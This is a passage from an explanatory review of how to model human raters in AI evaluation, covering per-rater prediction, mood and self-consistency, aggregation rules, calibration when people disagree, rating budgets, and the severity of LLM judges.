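A model that knows nothing about a new rater can only predict what a typical rater would say, so its prediction is a rater-independent score with the same error floor. The important difference between designs is how quickly each can improve as the new rater's ratings arrive.

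| Design | With no ratings from the new rater | With a few ratings |
|---|---|---|
| LLM-Rubric | Use the shared weights alone | Train personal weights |
| One output per rater | Average the existing outputs | Train a new output |
| Embedding | Use an average list of numbers | Estimate the person's list |
| Groups | Average the groups' predictions | Choose the group that agrees best |
| Jury | Ask jurors with similar characteristics | Model the person as a new juror |
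| Past scores or a profile in the prompt | Prompt without them | Add them to the prompt |
| Predicted spread | No change | No change |

Most of these entries describe what the designs allow, because few of the studies tested them. Hashemi and colleagues propose handling a user who has never given feedback with the shared weights and any information about that user's characteristics or behaviour. But all 13 people in their test on real conversations had also rated the simulated ones. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in the 2025 competition, where every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. Testing on new raters matters because the benefit of modelling raters disappeared for new raters in Gantt and colleagues' experiment.

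The available evidence on how many conversations a model needs from each rater is indirect. LLM-Rubric predicted ratings reasonably well with 20% of the training data, or about six conversations per rater, and improved little after 80%, or about 25. These figures probably overstate how many a new rater would need, because the experiment also reduced the data used to train the weights shared by all raters. If those weights had already been trained on many people, the network would only have to learn how the new rater differs from the others.

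Putting a new rater's past scores in the prompt is the most practical way to start, since it requires no further training and works from the first rating. Grouping should also work with few ratings, because choosing between three groups takes less information than estimating hundreds of weights. A separate output or full set of weights for each rater makes more sense for a stable panel whose members each rate dozens of texts, like the one at Microsoft.

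A proper test would leave some raters out of training, then reveal their ratings a few at a time and measure the model's error after 0, 5, 10 and 20 ratings from each rater. It should also compare the model with a baseline that only adds a simple offset for each rater. Without that baseline, we can't tell whether an elaborate model has learned what people value or just how generously they rate.

### The cost to privacy

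To predict a rater's answers well, a model has to store or receive information about that person's preferences. Hashemi and colleagues warn that such data need careful protection, and that someone could use the predictions to produce text that appeals to a person while misleading or exploiting them. For example, a company could use predictions of which answers satisfy Ben to make its chatbot more helpful to him or to keep him talking.

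Removing names offers limited protection. Chen and colleagues' classifier could identify a rater from 50 answers and explanations, although it only had to choose among four people. Picking one person out of thousands would be harder, and scores without explanations reveal less. But a long record of ratings on controversial texts could reveal someone's political or religious views even if nobody could recognise their style.

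Hashemi and colleagues suggest that some projects could train the network with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that the finished network would be nearly the same without any one person's data. This suits the shared weights, which combine answers from many raters, but it is harder to reconcile with personal weights, which are meant to record how one person differs from the others. A project could instead publish only the shared weights and let each rater keep or delete their own personal weights.

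Giving the model less information usually makes it less useful. *Puda* (2026) tested this in a related setting, a system that lets people control how much personal data an AI service receives. Personalisation tended to be worse when the system shared less data. The size of the loss is uncertain because an LLM judge scored the results, and its scores correlated at only about 0.5 with the average scores from eight people.

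The trade-off is smaller for some kinds of data than for others. Because demographic details added so little to Sorensen and Choi's predictions, a project with a few dozen ratings from each person can probably predict scores without their age, gender and ethnicity. It may still need those details to check whether the predictions are equally accurate for different groups.

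## Does a rater's mood change the score, and can it be modelled?

LLM-Rubric learns each rater's lasting habits, so its prediction for Ann doesn't change with her mood. It also assumes that her answers to the nine questions are independent once we know the text and who is rating it. If Ann gives a conversation a surprisingly low score for conciseness, the model doesn't lower its prediction of her score for naturalness. Hashemi and colleagues suggest in a footnote that one could relax this assumption by making all of a rater's answers about a text depend on a latent variable, such as the rater's mood. They did not build or test such a model, but a simple version is easy to write down.

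### Adding a mood term

For each question, the rater's underlying answer would be:

answer = prediction from the text and rater + mood + error

The mood term is the same for all of a rater's answers about a text, while the error differs from answer to answer. Both average zero. Thresholds then turn the underlying answers into scores from 1 to 4.

Suppose mood has a variance of 0.5 and error has a variance of 1. The deviation of each answer from its prediction then has a variance of 1.5. For two answers about the same text, the deviations share only the mood, so their correlation is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or 1/3. LLM-Rubric assumes that this correlation is 0.

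The difference matters most when we average several answers. Averaging eight criteria cuts the error variance to 1/8, or 0.125, but leaves the mood variance at 0.5, for a total of 0.625. If we assumed the answers were independent, we would calculate 1.5 ÷ 8, or about 0.19, and be far too confident in the average. Adding questions can't bring the variance below 0.5, because the same mood affects every answer. Averaging over more raters can reduce it further if their moods are unrelated, and with three raters it falls to 0.625 ÷ 3, or about 0.21.

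The model can also estimate a rater's mood from her earlier answers. If Ann's eight answers are 1 point below their predictions on average, and both terms follow a bell curve, the best estimate of her mood is −0.5 ÷ 0.625, or −0.8, so we should lower her predicted satisfaction by 0.8. Before she has answered anything, the best estimate is 0 and the prediction doesn't change.

To add mood to LLM-Rubric itself, we could give the network a mood value m as an extra input and average over the values it might take:

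P(all nine answers) = ∫ P(answer 1 | text, rater, m) × … × P(answer 9 | text, rater, m) × p(m) dm

The answers are still independent for any particular mood, but they become correlated when we don't know the mood.

Mood can also distort estimates of severity. If Ann rates all her conversations in one bad afternoon, she will look severe no matter how many she rates. If the mood variance is 0.5 and she spreads the work over five days with unrelated moods, mood contributes only 0.1 to the variance of her estimated severity.

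### Other causes of the same pattern

Correlated answers can have causes other than mood. A halo effect would also move all of Ann's answers about a conversation in the same direction, as would a quality of the text that the model doesn't account for, such as a serious mistake that the LLM didn't detect.

Answering one question can also influence the answer to the next. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which people judged whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. With both questions on one screen, they found hate speech in 41.3% of tweets and offensive language in 40.0%. In one version that arranged the questions differently, the figures were 39.3% and 33.8%.

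We can tell some of these causes apart by looking at other ratings.

| Cause of a low set of answers | Other raters, same text | Same rater, other texts that session | Same rater, same text, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad mood | Normal | Low | Normal |
| Halo effect from a bad impression | Normal | Normal | Probably low |
| Fault that the model missed | Low | Normal | Low |
| Personal dislike that the model missed | Normal | Low for similar texts | Low |

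The mood in the footnote affects the rating of only one text. With one rating per text, we can't distinguish it from a halo effect, because both affect one rater's answers about one text. A mood that lasts a whole session is easier to identify. Researchers would need to record when each rating took place and show the texts in random order, since a run of bad texts could otherwise look like a bad mood. They could then check whether a rater's deviations on different texts are more alike within a session than between sessions.

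Even this test could miss a mood, because earlier texts can affect later scores in either direction. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) describes a study in which people tended to label a neutral face with the emotion of the faces before it. This would make neighbouring ratings more alike, as mood does. But in an Estonian study where people rated how subjective texts were, one rater thought that seeing several subjective texts in a row made the next one seem more objective. Such a contrast makes neighbouring ratings less alike and could hide the effect of a mood.

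Eckes and Jin (2022) fitted a model of the halo effect in two studies of examiners who scored writing on several criteria with a four-category scale. The model fitted the scores well, but no better than a basic Rasch model without a halo term. In the second study, they used it to identify three raters who may have been subject to the effect. A mood model should also be compared with a simpler model, since it too could fit well without fitting any better.

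### Daily effects in film ratings

The closest thing to a fitted mood model comes from film recommendations. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings, each from 1 to 5 stars, by about half a million Netflix customers. The simplest model predicts a rating from the overall average, the customer's leniency and the film's popularity. Koren then let these quantities change over time, and finally added a separate adjustment for each customer on each day they rated films.

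| Model | Typical error, in stars |
|---|---|
| No changes over time | 0.9799 |
| Film popularity changes | 0.9771 |
| Each customer's leniency also drifts gradually | 0.9731 |
| Each customer also has an adjustment for each day | 0.9605 |

The daily adjustments reduced the error by only 0.013 stars, about three times as much as modelling gradual drift did. Koren noticed that the ratings a customer gave on one day tended to cluster around a single value. This might reflect the customer's mood, but Koren notes that the ratings could also have influenced one another, or that a different member of the household could have been using the account. Customers may also have rated similar films together. Someone who rates all their favourite thrillers in one evening will give many high scores, whatever their mood.

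The test ratings came later than the ratings used to fit the model, and many fell on days for which the model had no other ratings from that customer. A later version of *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* explains that the daily adjustment is zero on those days. Fitting the adjustment still improves predictions because it stops a few unusually high or low days from distorting the estimate of a customer's lasting habits. A mood term in LLM-Rubric could likewise improve the estimates of the personal weights, even if nobody can predict a rater's next mood.

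Koren also looked for regular patterns, such as a difference between weekdays and weekends, but found none that substantially improved predictions. There is little direct evidence about the time of day. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) describes a system that chooses raters according to their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. The system reduced labelling errors, but the raters were simulations programmed so that mood and fatigue affected their performance. The thesis shows how one might use this information if mood and fatigue affect real raters, but it doesn't test whether they do.

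### How often do people contradict themselves?

Before looking for effects of mood, we need to know how much a rater's scores change from one occasion to another. This variation is the occasion part of a score, which some researchers call occasion noise. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) found only 56 papers that measured it among more than 80,000 on language processing. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people's labels for offensive language differ, also leaves out self-agreement and the order of the texts.

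Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 online workers to label the same items twice, two weeks apart. The items, 50 for each of four tasks, had all caused disagreement among earlier raters.

| Task | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
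| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |

Overall, people repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and matched someone else's 66.7%. No individual's self-agreement was above 81.5%, so the result doesn't come from a few careless workers. On offensive language, two people contradicted each other 31.7% of the time, and individuals contradicted themselves 25.6%. The result for two-option choices in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* implies that only the difference, about 6 points, reflects lasting differences between people. Such differences would probably account for a larger share of the disagreement on items that had not been chosen for disagreement.

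Most of this inconsistency may be unrelated to mood. A rater torn between two labels who picks one at random each time will contradict themselves half the time, even in the same mood. Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would separate ambiguous items from items on which people firmly disagree. But when two experts sorted the items into these types, the sorting did not explain the agreement rates, and the experts often disagreed with each other.

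People can be very consistent on more technical tasks. The only rater in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), who labelled parts of speech in medieval Latin, gave repeated phrases the same labels 99.3% of the time, although the repeats were weeks or months apart. The paper notes that this is an upper limit, because repeated phrases are the easiest to label consistently.

Abercrombie and colleagues also cite two studies in which people became less consistent as the time between ratings grew. Their standards may have changed, or they may have remembered fewer of their first answers.

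### Mood, fatigue, learning and drift

If a rater's scores do change systematically, the timing can help to identify the reason.

| Change | Typical pattern | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Affects a session, then passes | Compare many sessions with texts in random order |
| Fatigue | Grows during a session and fades after rest | Compare early and late ratings within sessions |
| Learning | Grows with practice and lasts | Repeat texts before and after practice, with a comparison group that doesn't practise |
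| Drift | Standards move gradually and may not return | Repeat texts on several dates over weeks or months |

Repeating a rating task once can show that scores changed, but rarely why. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had three people score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). Four months later, two of them scored 250 of the texts again. The correlations between each rater's old and new scores were only 0.579 and 0.419, but agreement between the two raters on these texts rose from less than 0.25 to 0.678.

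The raters' apparent convergence on a shared standard may simply reflect how the texts were chosen. The researchers picked 220 of the 250 because one person's first score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were probably flukes that were unlikely to recur. Across all 1,000 texts, these two raters' scores had already correlated at 0.627 in the first round, so the later 0.678 is close to their usual level. The selection probably also made the raters look less consistent with themselves than they would on ordinary texts. The study is good evidence of occasion noise, but it can't separate the effects of mood from those of drift, misreading or the order of the texts.

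*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) was designed to detect learning. Twenty-five people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in dialogues. Each labelled 30 texts, then about 174 others, and then the original 30 again. On average, they kept 65% of their labels for a technique. Their self-agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.442 overall, 0.514 among experts and 0.394 among the others.

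Some of the changes went consistently in one direction. In the second round, raters used the label "liking" 25% less often and "labeling" 46% more often, and the most common change was from "liking" to "labeling". A better understanding of the categories would explain this more easily than a passing mood. The raters also became more certain of their answers and faster, taking 5.9 minutes per text instead of 6.6.

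Practice may not be the only reason. After the first round, the researchers held a session to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings, and this could have changed how people used the labels. The raters also reported a workload about a fifth higher at the end, so fatigue may have affected the second round. Language models trained on second-round labels predicted the labels for the other texts slightly better than models trained on first-round labels, scoring 0.536 compared with 0.521 in the largest test. But the raters labelled those other texts after the question session too, so the second-round labels may match them better without being more accurate.

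Two measurements can also miss learning that doesn't go steadily in one direction. *How do raters learn to rate?* (2023) followed new essay raters through a certification programme and described a U-shaped learning curve. Researchers who compared only the two ends of such a curve could conclude that nothing had changed.

Longer intervals are better suited to finding drift. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, such as "disruption" or "return". Shvets did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.47 to 0.73 for the boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. Unfamiliarity with the scheme can't explain the unstable labels, because Shvets invented it.

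One person's readings can't show how common this pattern is. They also can't show whether Shvets's interpretation changed over the months or whether the labels were uncertain each time. Shvets proposes repeating the task after a short interval. If the labels changed just as much, a change in interpretation over months would not be necessary to explain the result.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports the pattern most like a mood. Two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". Of 80 hidden repeats, one rater gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. One rater called 5.6% of the examples from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, whereas fatigue would normally make it rise. A mood or a new threshold could explain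 the jump between days. But two batches are too few to show whether the rate would have returned to normal, and the researchers had analysed the first batch before the second was labelled, which may have influenced the rater.

Existing models of changing severity could help with longer studies. Some versions of the many-facet Rasch model give each rater a separate severity for each day, and some assume that it stays close to the previous day's value:

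severity today = severity yesterday + random change

This suits gradual drift, because each change carries over to the following days. For mood, a better model would give each rater a stable severity and add a separate, temporary term for each session:

severity in this session = usual severity + mood

If Ann scores strictly on a bad day, the first model predicts that she will still be strict the next day, while the second predicts that she will return to normal. A study with many dated sessions per rater could test which model better predicts the next session's scores.

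## What should an evaluation report when its raters disagree?

Suppose LLM-Rubric predicts that Ann would give a new chatbot answer a 2 and Ben would give it a 4. Both predictions can be correct without settling how good the answer is. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that their network "does not produce ground truth", and they doubt that purely objective scores exist except for very precise questions. Actual scores from Ann and Ben wouldn't settle the question either, so someone has to choose whose scores count and how to combine them.

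### Whose scores, and which rule?

Hashemi and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed set of trusted raters, who might have more training, information or time than the others. A group of people who discuss each text and reach a verdict together could also count as one trusted rater. The network predicts each trusted rater's score for every text. Everyone else's scores still help to train the network but don't count towards the result.

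The table applies three rules to answers that the same four trusted raters score from 1 to 4.

| Answer | Scores | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Q | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3.25 | 1 | 4 |
| R | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Q has the highest mean score but also received the lowest single score. The mean suits a developer who compares versions of a chatbot over many conversations and accepts that one user's gain can offset another's loss. The lowest score suits medical advice, where a lone rater who gives a 1 may have noticed a dangerous mistake. The highest score suits a search for relevant documents. Hashemi and colleagues give the example of lawyers who want to review any document that at least one trusted colleague would consider relevant.

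The lowest and highest scores are sensitive to mistakes and to the size of the panel. If each lawyer wrongly marks 5% of irrelevant documents as relevant, and their mistakes are independent, three lawyers would send 14% of the irrelevant documents to review and ten would send 40%. The highest predicted score can also understate the chance that at least one lawyer would call a document relevant. If a model gives each of three lawyers a 30% chance of doing so, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one would is 66%.

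P and R are equally good by the mean, although nobody gave R a 3. As in Hashemi and colleagues' example, averaging a 2 and a 4 hides the rater who disagrees. They think developers need to see scores both with and without averaging, and they propose a dashboard that shows both. The lowest averaged scores belong to conversations that the raters as a whole would dislike, while the lowest unaveraged scores also reveal conversations that are bad for particular raters, even if the rest would love them.

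Unaveraged scores are useful to a developer who wants to know which people the chatbot serves badly. The evaluation should show which rater gave each score, because a chatbot that gets all its 2s from one person has a different problem from one that gets an occasional 2 from everyone.

The dashboard would also show an uncertainty range, found by repeating the calculation with randomly redrawn texts and raters. Hashemi and colleagues caution that this range is probably too narrow. The predictions for all the raters start from the same LLM's answers, so if those answers are wrong about a conversation, the predictions will tend to be off in the same direction for every rater.

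Statistical methods cannot determine which raters to include or how to weight them. Suppose experts would give a detailed answer a 4 and beginners would give it a 2. A panel of eight experts and two beginners produces a mean of 3.6, and a panel of two experts and eight beginners produces 2.4. Both averages are accurate, and more ratings would only make each more precise. Which one to report depends on whose satisfaction matters, which is a value judgement. Weighting every rater equally is also a value judgement, because it assumes that we want to please them all equally.

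The panel may not include the people a text affects. Hashemi and colleagues advise against making user satisfaction the only goal of a dialogue system, since a conversation can satisfy the user and still encourage violence or reveal someone else's private information. An evaluation should therefore report its raters, weights and rule, and show whether another reasonable choice would change the conclusion. If one chatbot beats another under both the expert and the beginner weighting, readers don't need to agree on which weighting is right.

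### Confidence without a correct answer

Many evaluations also check whether a model's confidence is justified. A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so of all the texts to which it assigns a label with 80% confidence, about 80% should have that label. The usual measure sorts predictions into groups with similar confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of texts in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

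Researchers usually calculate accuracy by counting the majority label as correct. Suppose that for each of 1,000 sentence pairs, 60% of people say that the second sentence follows from the first and 40% say it doesn't. A model that predicts people's answers perfectly gives "follows" a probability of 60%. Because the majority label is always "follows", the model is counted as right every time, but its confidence is only 60%, so its calibration error is 0.40. The error would fall to zero only if the model gave "follows" a probability of 100%, which would misrepresent what people think.

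*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on about 1,500 sentence pairs with 100 labels each, taken from a dataset of cases on which earlier raters had disagreed. It compared the language model RoBERTa with an imaginary perfect predictor that gives each label a probability equal to the share of people who chose it. It also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that uses a single number to make all of a model's predictions more or less confident.

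| | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the majority label | 74% | 74% | 100% |
| Calibration error | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| Average distance from people's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By the usual measure, the perfect predictor has the worst calibration of the three. Temperature scaling seems to fix RoBERTa's calibration almost completely, but the model's predictions are hardly any closer to what people answered. Scaling reduced the number of very bad predictions, but it also made some predictions that had been exactly right less accurate.

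Baan and colleagues propose three replacements, which all compare the model's probabilities for a text with the shares of people who chose each label. One checks whether the labels come in the same order, from most to least popular. Another compares entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, to see whether the model is as undecided as people are divided. The strictest is the distance in the last row of the table:

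distance = ½ × sum over labels of |model's probability − share of people|

If people split 60%, 35% and 5% over three labels and the model predicts 80%, 15% and 5%, the distance is 0.20. The model ranks the labels correctly, but the entropy is too low because it gives the first label too much probability. If the model predicts 35%, 60% and 5%, the entropy is exactly right but the ranking is wrong. Neither of the simpler checks, ranking or entropy, is therefore enough by itself.

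These checks need many ratings of each text, because a small sample can make even a perfect model look wrong. If the population splits 60 to 40 between two labels and each text has only three raters, a model that predicts that split would appear to be off by 0.23 on average, about as bad as RoBERTa's real error. Baan and colleagues used random samples of 20 labels to estimate how well a realistic model could do, and RoBERTa made large errors far more often than those samples did.

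We can check a rater-specific model's calibration with only one rating per person. We know what Ann answered, even if there is no fact about the text's quality, so we can test whether she gives a 4 about 30% of the time when the model predicts a 30% chance of it. Hashemi and colleagues ran this check on satisfaction scores for the simulated conversations and found calibration errors below 0.05 for each of the four answers. However, they pooled the raters, so overconfidence about Ann could cancel underconfidence about Ben. A model with useless predictions could also pass, by ignoring the text and always predicting how often each score occurs overall.

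### More texts or more raters?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could collect one rating for each of 1,000 texts or 20 ratings for each of 50 texts. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026), a post for a general audience, says that the usual three to five raters per text are often too few, that reliable results often need more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

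The advice comes from a simulation in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). For each imaginary text, the simulator draws a probability for every possible answer, using patterns from real datasets. Human raters and model A both answer according to these probabilities. Model B is worse because its probabilities mix 70% of the human ones with 30% random noise. *Forest vs Tree* varies the number of ratings and the number of raters per text, runs each combination 1,000 times, and checks whether a statistical test can tell that A is better.

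The table shows the smallest budget that worked and the number of raters per text that gave the clearest result at that budget. "Majority" compares the most common answers, and "distribution" compares how often each answer occurs.

| Ratings of | Majority: budget / raters per text | Distribution: budget / raters per text | Texts in the distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 / 1 | 1,000 / 120 | about 8 |
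| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 1,000 / 1 | 500 / 80 | about 6 |
| Offensive texts | 2,500 / 2 | 1,000 / 140 | about 7 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 / 1 | 250 / 40 | about 6 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 / 100 | 250 / 240 | about 1 |

The best design therefore depends on what the evaluation reports. One or two raters per text worked best for reporting the majority's answer on four of the five datasets, while the best results for reporting the full range of opinion came from dozens or hundreds of raters.

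But the last column shows why these designs shouldn't be copied, since one tweet can't represent all the tweets a model will see. The simulation can use so few texts because B has the same kind of fault everywhere, whereas a real chatbot may be excellent on billing questions and poor on security. The simulator also draws as many answers from each model as from the human raters, so part of the benefit of more raters may come from measuring the models better. Collecting more model answers is much cheaper than hiring people.

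Pandita and colleagues also found, however, that one to eight raters per text worked best, even for distributions, when the goal was the most precise estimate of the difference between the models rather than the clearest test result. They say they haven't validated the simulation by collecting new ratings. *Forest vs Tree* is good evidence that the right number of raters depends on the measure, but its support for any particular number is weak.

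A simple formula explains why an average score needs more texts. If N texts get K ratings each, and we set aside differences in severity, the variance of the overall average is:

text variance ÷ N + remaining variance ÷ (N × K)

With a fixed budget, the total number of ratings (N texts × K ratings per text) doesn't change, so the design affects only the first part, the text variance divided by N, which shrinks as N grows. If the text variance is 0.25, the remaining variance is 0.5 and the budget is 600 ratings, the standard error is 0.035 with one rating per text, 0.046 with three and 0.071 with ten. This agrees with Riley and colleagues' finding that single ratings of more documents gave more stable rankings of translation systems. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt that, under certain assumptions about comparisons between two options,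 labelling new texts can be better than relabelling old ones when the budget is large.

But one rating per text can't show how much people disagree about it. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a companion to *Forest vs Tree* that covers seven datasets, found that using as many as 100 ratings per text could make comparisons more reproducible.

An evaluation can need many more ratings once it accounts for rater severity, which the formula leaves out. *Forest vs Tree* treats every rating as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real ratings and kept track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, the same people rated whole batches of 20 comments. A comparison of majority answers needed 500 ratings to tell the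 better model from the worse one when the analysis ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept them together. One rater per comment still worked best for majority answers, but for one measure of the whole distribution, the best number of raters per comment rose from 9 to 20.

A sensible compromise is to collect one or two ratings for most texts and at least 20 for a smaller set. The first group gives a precise average over varied texts, and the second shows how much people disagree. Baan and colleagues similarly recommend collecting several ratings per text in at least a small test set.

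### Does an LLM judge remove the problem?

An LLM judge can score every text for little money, but the choice of raters still matters. Three studies from 2026 applied the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates rater severity and text quality together, and found that LLM judges differ from people and from one another much as human raters do.

Sachdeva and Boudol used a survey in which 11,143 people had answered ten questions about 50,070 social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They asked nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same questions about 70 comments that had more than 200 human ratings each. They then estimated how severe each model was, keeping the hatefulness of the comments and the difficulty of the questions at the values estimated from people's answers.

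All nine models were less severe than the median person. A high score on this scale means more hate, so the models reported signs of hate more readily. Among a larger group of 33 models, more capable ones tended to be more severe (a correlation of 0.52), and so closer to people.

A single severity value per model hides differences between questions, question orders and target groups, and shifting all of a model's scores equally would not correct for them. Given their general severity, all nine models were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Asking the questions in reverse order made four of the less capable models significantly more severe. All nine also had a lower threshold for hate than their general severity would predict when a comment was about Muslims.

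An evaluation that reports only the agreement between LLMs can also miss a scale that doesn't work. On the question about violence, the nine models' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.758. But the thresholds between the five possible answers were in the wrong order, so at least one answer was never the most likely, however violent the comment. This can happen if the models agree about which comments belong at the two ends and rarely use the answers in between.

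When Sachdeva and Boudol built a scale from the LLMs' answers alone, its ranking of the comments correlated at 0.916 with the human scale. LLM judges can therefore order texts well even when their scores don't mean the same thing as people's scores.

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, found a much weaker match with human scores, but a similar contrast between how judges order essays and how high they score them. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each. On average, the most lenient judge scored 30 points above the human reference and the strictest 189 below it. Yet all twelve correlated similarly with the human scores, between .47 and .56, so a team that chose a judge by correlation would not notice the 219-point difference between the most lenient and the strictest.

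Trained human raters can be much more alike than LLM judges. Sunkavalli also used four sets of English essays, each scored by two trained people. The two people's average scores differed by no more than 1% of the scale, while those of the eleven LLM judges differed by 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will usually have a wider range than two, but after adjusting for that, the LLM judges' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

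These differences matter most when a score decides an outcome, such as whether an essay passes. If we take the human scores as correct, one strict judge would wrongly fail 56% of all the Brazilian essays at a pass mark of 600. Its average severity was estimated from 100 essays with human scores. Adjusting its scores by that amount cut the wrongful fails to 10%, but the judge then wrongly passed another 16%. Having a judge score the same essay more than once made its average score more stable but brought it little closer to the human score.

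Severity also changes when a company updates its model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched mid-year would see scores fall even if the essays were no worse. Rescoring 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect the change for four of the five version changes in the study. An evaluation should report an LLM judge's exact version, its prompt, and how much higher or lower it scores on average than a named group of people.

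A panel of LLM judges might at least show which texts divide people. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* tested a similar idea using the scores that 17 small open models and eight human raters gave the same 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The researchers fitted a Rasch model to each group's scores, then measured how far the scores for each summary and criterion were from the Rasch model's predictions. A large gap means that raters found the summary hard to judge consistently on that criterion.

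The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their gaps correlated at only 0.145. The LLMs had more difficulty than people with factual consistency and less with coherence. Using only the larger models and the three expert raters raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for the gaps stayed at 0.09. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so current frontier models may do better, but for now disagreement among LLM judges is a poor substitute for asking several people.

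The uncertainty of a single LLM is also an unreliable guide to how much people disagree. If an LLM judge gives a 2 and a 4 a probability of 50% each, we can't conclude that half of people will choose each score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) shows how much this spread depends on the prompt. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 9, its probability distribution over the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. When it had to write a short explanation first, the standard deviation fell to about 0.3. People's disagreement about the answers was the same in both cases, so the spread can't be a direct measure of it.

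The probabilities are still useful for scoring, although averaging over them gives a single score for everyone. Wang and colleagues found that in 92 of 120 comparisons, the probability-weighted mean score identified the answer people preferred more accurately than the most likely score did, partly because the mean produced fewer ties.

### What a dataset has to keep

Most of these analyses are impossible if a dataset contains only one combined score per text. The table lists what the data should include.

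| Keep | Why |
|---|---|
| A code for each rater, the same across all texts | To estimate severity and taste, and to avoid treating 20 ratings from one person as 20 opinions |
| Every single score, for every criterion | To apply a different rule or different weights later |
| The date, session and order of the ratings | To look for mood, fatigue, drift and the influence of earlier texts |
| Which raters scored which texts, with enough overlap to connect them | To separate strict raters from poor texts |

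Public benchmarks often omit rater codes, which left Pandita and colleagues with few datasets to choose from. Each of the Brazilian essays comes with one set of human scores and no information about who gave them, so Sunkavalli could measure how far the LLM judges were from the human scores but not how strict or consistent the human raters had been. Datasets can identify raters by code instead of name, but removing names offers limited protection, so sensitive data may still need restricted access.

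Individual scores matter because they can't be recovered from an average. The order of the ratings is the easiest item to keep, since rating software usually records it already. For LLM judges, the equivalent record is the model version, the full prompt with the order of its questions, and the raw output. One of Sunkavalli's twelve judges became unavailable halfway through the study, and without saved outputs nobody could have checked its scores.

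Overlap has to be part of the plan before anyone starts rating. Some newer methods need less overlap. For example, *AltRA-Test* (2026) can test an LLM judge against people who have each labelled only a few items, which competing methods can't do. But like any test that relies on human labels, it can't detect a bias that the people and the LLM share.

The Microsoft study could have had more overlap between raters for the same money. It collected 750 ratings, three for each of 250 conversations. If all 24 raters had scored the same ten conversations, that would have used 240 ratings and left 510 for the other 240 conversations, or just over two each. The researchers could then have compared every rater directly with every other.
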